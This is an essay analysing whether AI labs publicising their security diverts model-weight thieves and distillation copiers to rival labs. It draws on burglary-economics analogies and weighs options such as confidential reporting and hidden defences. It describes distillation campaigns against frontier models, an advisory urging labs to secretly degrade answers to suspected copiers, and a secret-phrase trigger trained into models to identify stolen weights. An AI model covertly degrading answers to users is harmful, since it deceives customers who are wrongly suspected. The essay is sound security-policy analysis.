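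In *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, a post on a security company's blog, Wes (2026) argues that if one provider pays for tighter controls, "the collector simply shifts to a less restrictive route", which may be a rival's model. This is a plausible reading of the advisory, but Wes gives no figures for copiers who left one lab for another. Wes also notes that Google had detected copying by private companies and researchers but, in the activity it described, had not seen state hacking groups attack its frontier models directly.

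The labs' figures also do not show whether better defences at one lab push copiers towards another. Lawfare reports that Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, while Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is the total for three campaigns. Better defences at Google could explain the gap, but so could a stronger preference among copiers for Claude's coding skills, or the difference in how many attacks each figure covers.

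The labs could measure diversion by pooling their records. Anthropic already shares technical signs of copying with other labs. After one lab blocked a group of accounts, the others could check whether their traffic from that group rose over the following weeks more than traffic from groups that no lab had blocked. This would resemble the Dutch study of engine immobilisers, though it would measure copying rather than weight theft.

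### How publicity can help the weaker lab

Publicity can make B safer if B learns from it. Suppose A publishes its methods as well as its security level, and B copies them until an attack on B also has only a 20% chance of success. B's risk is then 10% from the one-attempt attacker, 18% from the persistent one and 20% from the one who attacks both. All three are lower than before A hardened.

The benefit to B depends on how quickly it catches up. Suppose the one-attempt attacker is equally likely to strike at any time during a year. If A keeps quiet and B does not improve, B's risk is 25%. If A publishes everything, B's risk is 50% until it catches up and 10% afterwards, so its average risk over the year is lower than 25% if it catches up within four and a half months. Against the persistent attacker, B has about ten months, because A's secret hardening would have raised B's risk anyway.

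Some measures take only weeks to copy, such as requiring a second person to approve access to model weights. Others, such as those needed for RAND's highest security level, would take a rival more than a few months to copy, however well another lab described them.

B can learn from a security level alone that it is behind, but not how to catch up. Knowing the methods would help it do that. The level is mainly useful to people who want to compare labs, including thieves. A lab that wants to help its rivals could send them its methods privately, but SecureWorld points out that competing labs have no established way to share security information on the scale the agencies want. The advisory also doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the labs would have.

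Falling behind can push a lab to improve its security. Mikos gives an example of ten residents who each face a 10% risk of burglary. Nine would lose $500 and the tenth would lose $1,500. If an alarm costs $75, only the tenth resident buys one. If it costs $51, her purchase raises the others' risk to about 11%. An alarm is then worth about $55 to each of them, up from $50, so they all buy one. The ten residents spend $510 in total and prevent a combined expected loss of $600.

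Mikos thinks such chain reactions are rare, because most people never adopt most precautions. Chain reactions may be more likely among AI labs, because lab B's risk from the one-attempt attacker rises by 25 percentage points, while each neighbour's risk in his example rises by only one.

A lab that hardens also benefits more if it publicises its security. Against the one-attempt attacker, hardening cuts A's risk from 25% to zero if A publicises it, but only to 10% if A keeps it secret. A rule that forced labs to keep their security levels secret would therefore weaken their incentive to improve them. If A did not harden, B would be no worse off against the one-attempt attacker than if A had hardened secretly, but the persistent attacker would commit 75 thefts per 100 attempts to get a model from the two labs, instead of 60.

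Customers and governments can also press labs with weak security to improve, provided they know which labs those are. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covered the report abroad within a day. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that experts responded by calling for stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment. It is too early to know whether either company will improve its security as a result.

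The coverage was also imprecise about the companies' security levels. Faisal reports that the reviews placed both companies at or just below RAND's third security level, while Mehta puts both below it. The difference could matter to a customer whose contract required that level.

#### When a lab admits a weakness

Bad news about a lab's security can make its rivals safer. Suppose an attack on lab A still has a 50% chance of success, while lab B has secretly reduced the chance of a successful attack on it to 20%. An attacker who can make only one attempt picks between them at random, so A's risk is 25% and B's is 10%. If A admits that it is the weaker lab, the attacker always chooses A, which raises A's risk to 50% and lowers B's to zero.

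Weak labs therefore have a reason to keep quiet about their security, and strong labs to publish. If every strong lab publishes, attackers may conclude that a silent lab is weak, so B can't avoid the comparison just by staying silent.

A lab can admit a weakness without marking itself as the easiest target if its rivals have the same weakness. For example, Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can stop a state that uses new chains of zero-days. An attacker who believed this would learn that an attack could succeed, but not which lab to attack first.

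### When diversion reduces the total harm

An attack on B instead of A can be better for society if a theft from A would do more damage. Mikos illustrates this with a town of 100 people, where ten are burgled each year. If burgled, ninety of the residents would lose $10,000 each. The other ten would lose $30,000 each, partly because their belongings have sentimental value, but their houses are no more attractive to burglars.

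An alarm costs $1,500 and keeps burglars away from its owner. The ten people with the most to lose buy one, because it saves each of them an average of $3,000. The others don't, because even after their risk rises to 11%, an alarm would save each of them only about $1,111. The town still has ten burglaries, but the total loss falls from $120,000 to $100,000. After paying $15,000 for alarms, the town is $5,000 better off.

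A's announcement helps society if it reduces the total expected harm from thefts at the two labs. With the one-attempt attacker, publicity lowers A's risk from 10% to zero and raises B's from 25% to 50%, so it helps only if a theft from A would do more than two and a half times as much damage as a theft from B. With the persistent attacker, publicity moves 5 percentage points of risk from A to B without adding any thefts, so it helps if a theft from A would do even slightly more damage than one from B.

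Both results assume the thief values the two models equally. For publicity to help, A's model has to be much more dangerous to the public without being much more useful to the thief. That might be true of a model with unusual knowledge of biological weapons if the thief is a government that only wants help with AI research, but not if the thief wants the weapons.

Mikos anticipates part of this objection with an example of two burglars who prefer rich houses. Twenty houses contain $10,000 each and eighty contain $5,000 each. Each burglar has time for ten burglaries. A burglary costs the first burglar $6,000 in effort and risk, and the second $3,000. If no house is protected, they rob all twenty rich houses and take $200,000. If the rich houses install effective visible protection, the first burglar gives up, because robbing a poorer house would cost him more than he would take. The second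 robs ten poorer houses and takes $50,000.

Protection at the most attractive targets can deter some attackers and send others to targets where they do less damage. Similarly, if only the leading lab's model justified a major operation, strong visible security there might make some states give up and others settle for an older or less capable model. This would make the public safer, but not the lab that owned the model they settled for.

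This gives governments a reason to want the strongest visible security at the lab with the most dangerous model, but much less reason to let labs with safer models advertise their security.

### Ways to reveal less

Governments could try to keep the benefits of openness while giving thieves less help. The table compares several arrangements, assuming an attacker who makes only one attempt. Before either lab hardens its security, B's risk from this attacker is 25%.

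| Arrangement | B's risk | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its own level | 50% | Whether the claim is true, unless an outsider verifies it |
| Labs report their levels to a government in confidence | 25% | Whether officials do anything about a weak lab |
| A regulator publishes only that both labs meet a common minimum | 25% if B already met it; 10% if B has to match A | Whether either lab does more than the minimum |
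| A public body announces that some labs use hidden measures | 25% | Which labs use them, and whether they work |
| A government pays both labs to install hidden measures as good as A's | 10% | What the money bought |

#### Confidential reports

Existing laws keep some security information out of public documents. A government that received every lab's security level in confidence could order the weakest lab to improve without telling thieves which one it was. It could also ask a lab with good methods to share them.

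Customers, researchers and voters would have to trust the officials. If a regulator knew for two years that a lab had weak security and did nothing, outsiders might never find out. An independent inspector or a committee of legislators could check the regulator's work, though this would add some risk of a leak.

Such leaks happen, as the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic shows. A leak could harm a lab with weak security more than planned publication would, because the lab would have no time to fix the problem first.

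#### A common minimum

A regulator could confirm that every lab meets a security standard and publish nothing about how far each exceeds it. The public would learn whether any lab is dangerously weak, but a thief would get no help in ranking those that pass.

The arrangement works only if every lab passes. If a regulator published a list of the labs that met the standard, B's absence would reveal that it was the weakest. The regulator could avoid this by giving B a private deadline and publishing the list only after every lab had passed, but the public would not know about B's weakness in the meantime.

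A single minimum also hides differences the public may care about. A lab with an exceptionally dangerous model would get the same pass as one with an ordinary model. Because A could no longer use its extra security to send attackers elsewhere, it would have less reason to exceed the minimum. The regulator would need to raise the minimum as models became more dangerous.

#### Hidden measures announced for the whole industry

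An industry body or government could announce, without naming any labs, that some of them use a specific hidden defence. Like LoJack, this could deter attackers for whom theft was barely worthwhile, without sending them to a particular rival.

The September 2026 advisory on distillation comes close to this. The agencies recommended that American AI companies alter the answers they give to accounts they suspect of copying. SecureWorld describes some of the possible changes, such as shallower reasoning or a different style. The companies would keep the changes secret, because a copier who knew could switch to another route. But the advisory is public, so every copier now has reason to doubt the answers from every lab.

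Some of the harm falls on honest customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user of a model may now wonder whether this is happening to them. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a company would first have to distinguish researchers from copiers.

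The measure may not stay secret either. According to eSecurity Planet, the copiers already test whether providers have altered their models' behaviour. If they discovered that one lab altered its answers and another did not, they would have a reason to copy the second lab's model instead. The hidden measure would then divert copying to a rival, as a visible one does.

Another hidden measure could help after someone has stolen a model's weights. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase. If a thief offered the stolen model to the public, its developer could identify it by typing the phrase. Labs could announce that some leading models contain such phrases without saying which. This might discourage someone who wanted to sell or release a stolen model, or a government that feared the diplomatic consequences of exposure. It would not affect a state that ran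 the model privately.

For any of these measures, someone the public trusted would need to confirm that the announcement was true. Otherwise the labs could claim to have hidden defences and get some of the deterrence without paying to build them.

#### Paying for hidden measures

LoJack's buyers received only a small part of its benefit, which was a good argument for subsidising it. But if the most likely thieves of AI models are states that no hidden defence will deter, a hidden defence at lab A does nothing to protect lab B, and it slightly raises B's risk if the attacker is persistent. The main argument for public money is then the harm that a stolen model could do to people outside the lab.

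Mikos warns that people with the most to lose tend to buy the most protection, and that subsidies can weaken this tendency. If a government gives one neighbourhood free protection, burglars may move to another where they do more damage. Similarly, a subsidy available only to American companies, or only to small ones, could divert attackers to labs where a theft would do more harm. A government could reduce the problem by giving priority to the labs whose models would do the most harm if stolen, and by subsidising protection for every lab that an attacker might consider instead.

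Taxpayers would find it hard to judge whether the government's money for security measures was well spent, because the government could not describe the measures in detail without helping thieves avoid them. Auditors with security clearances could test the measures and publish only whether they worked.

Mikos also discusses the opposite approach, a fee on precautions that divert crime. The fee would match the expected cost to the people who become victims instead. If a theft from B would cost $1 billion, and A's announcement raised B's risk by 25 percentage points, the fee would be $250 million. But to calculate the fee, a regulator would need to know how many attackers the announcement would divert, and nobody has measured that. A fee would also punish a lab for telling the public about its security.

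Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it may ignore the effects on labs outside its borders. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that responsibility for crimes that move easily may belong with a higher level of government, because a local one has no reason to consider the thefts it displaces elsewhere. California could push attackers towards labs in other states, and the United States could push them towards labs in Britain or France. Countries could agree to take each other's labs into account, but they would have to trust one another with information about their own labs' weaknesses.
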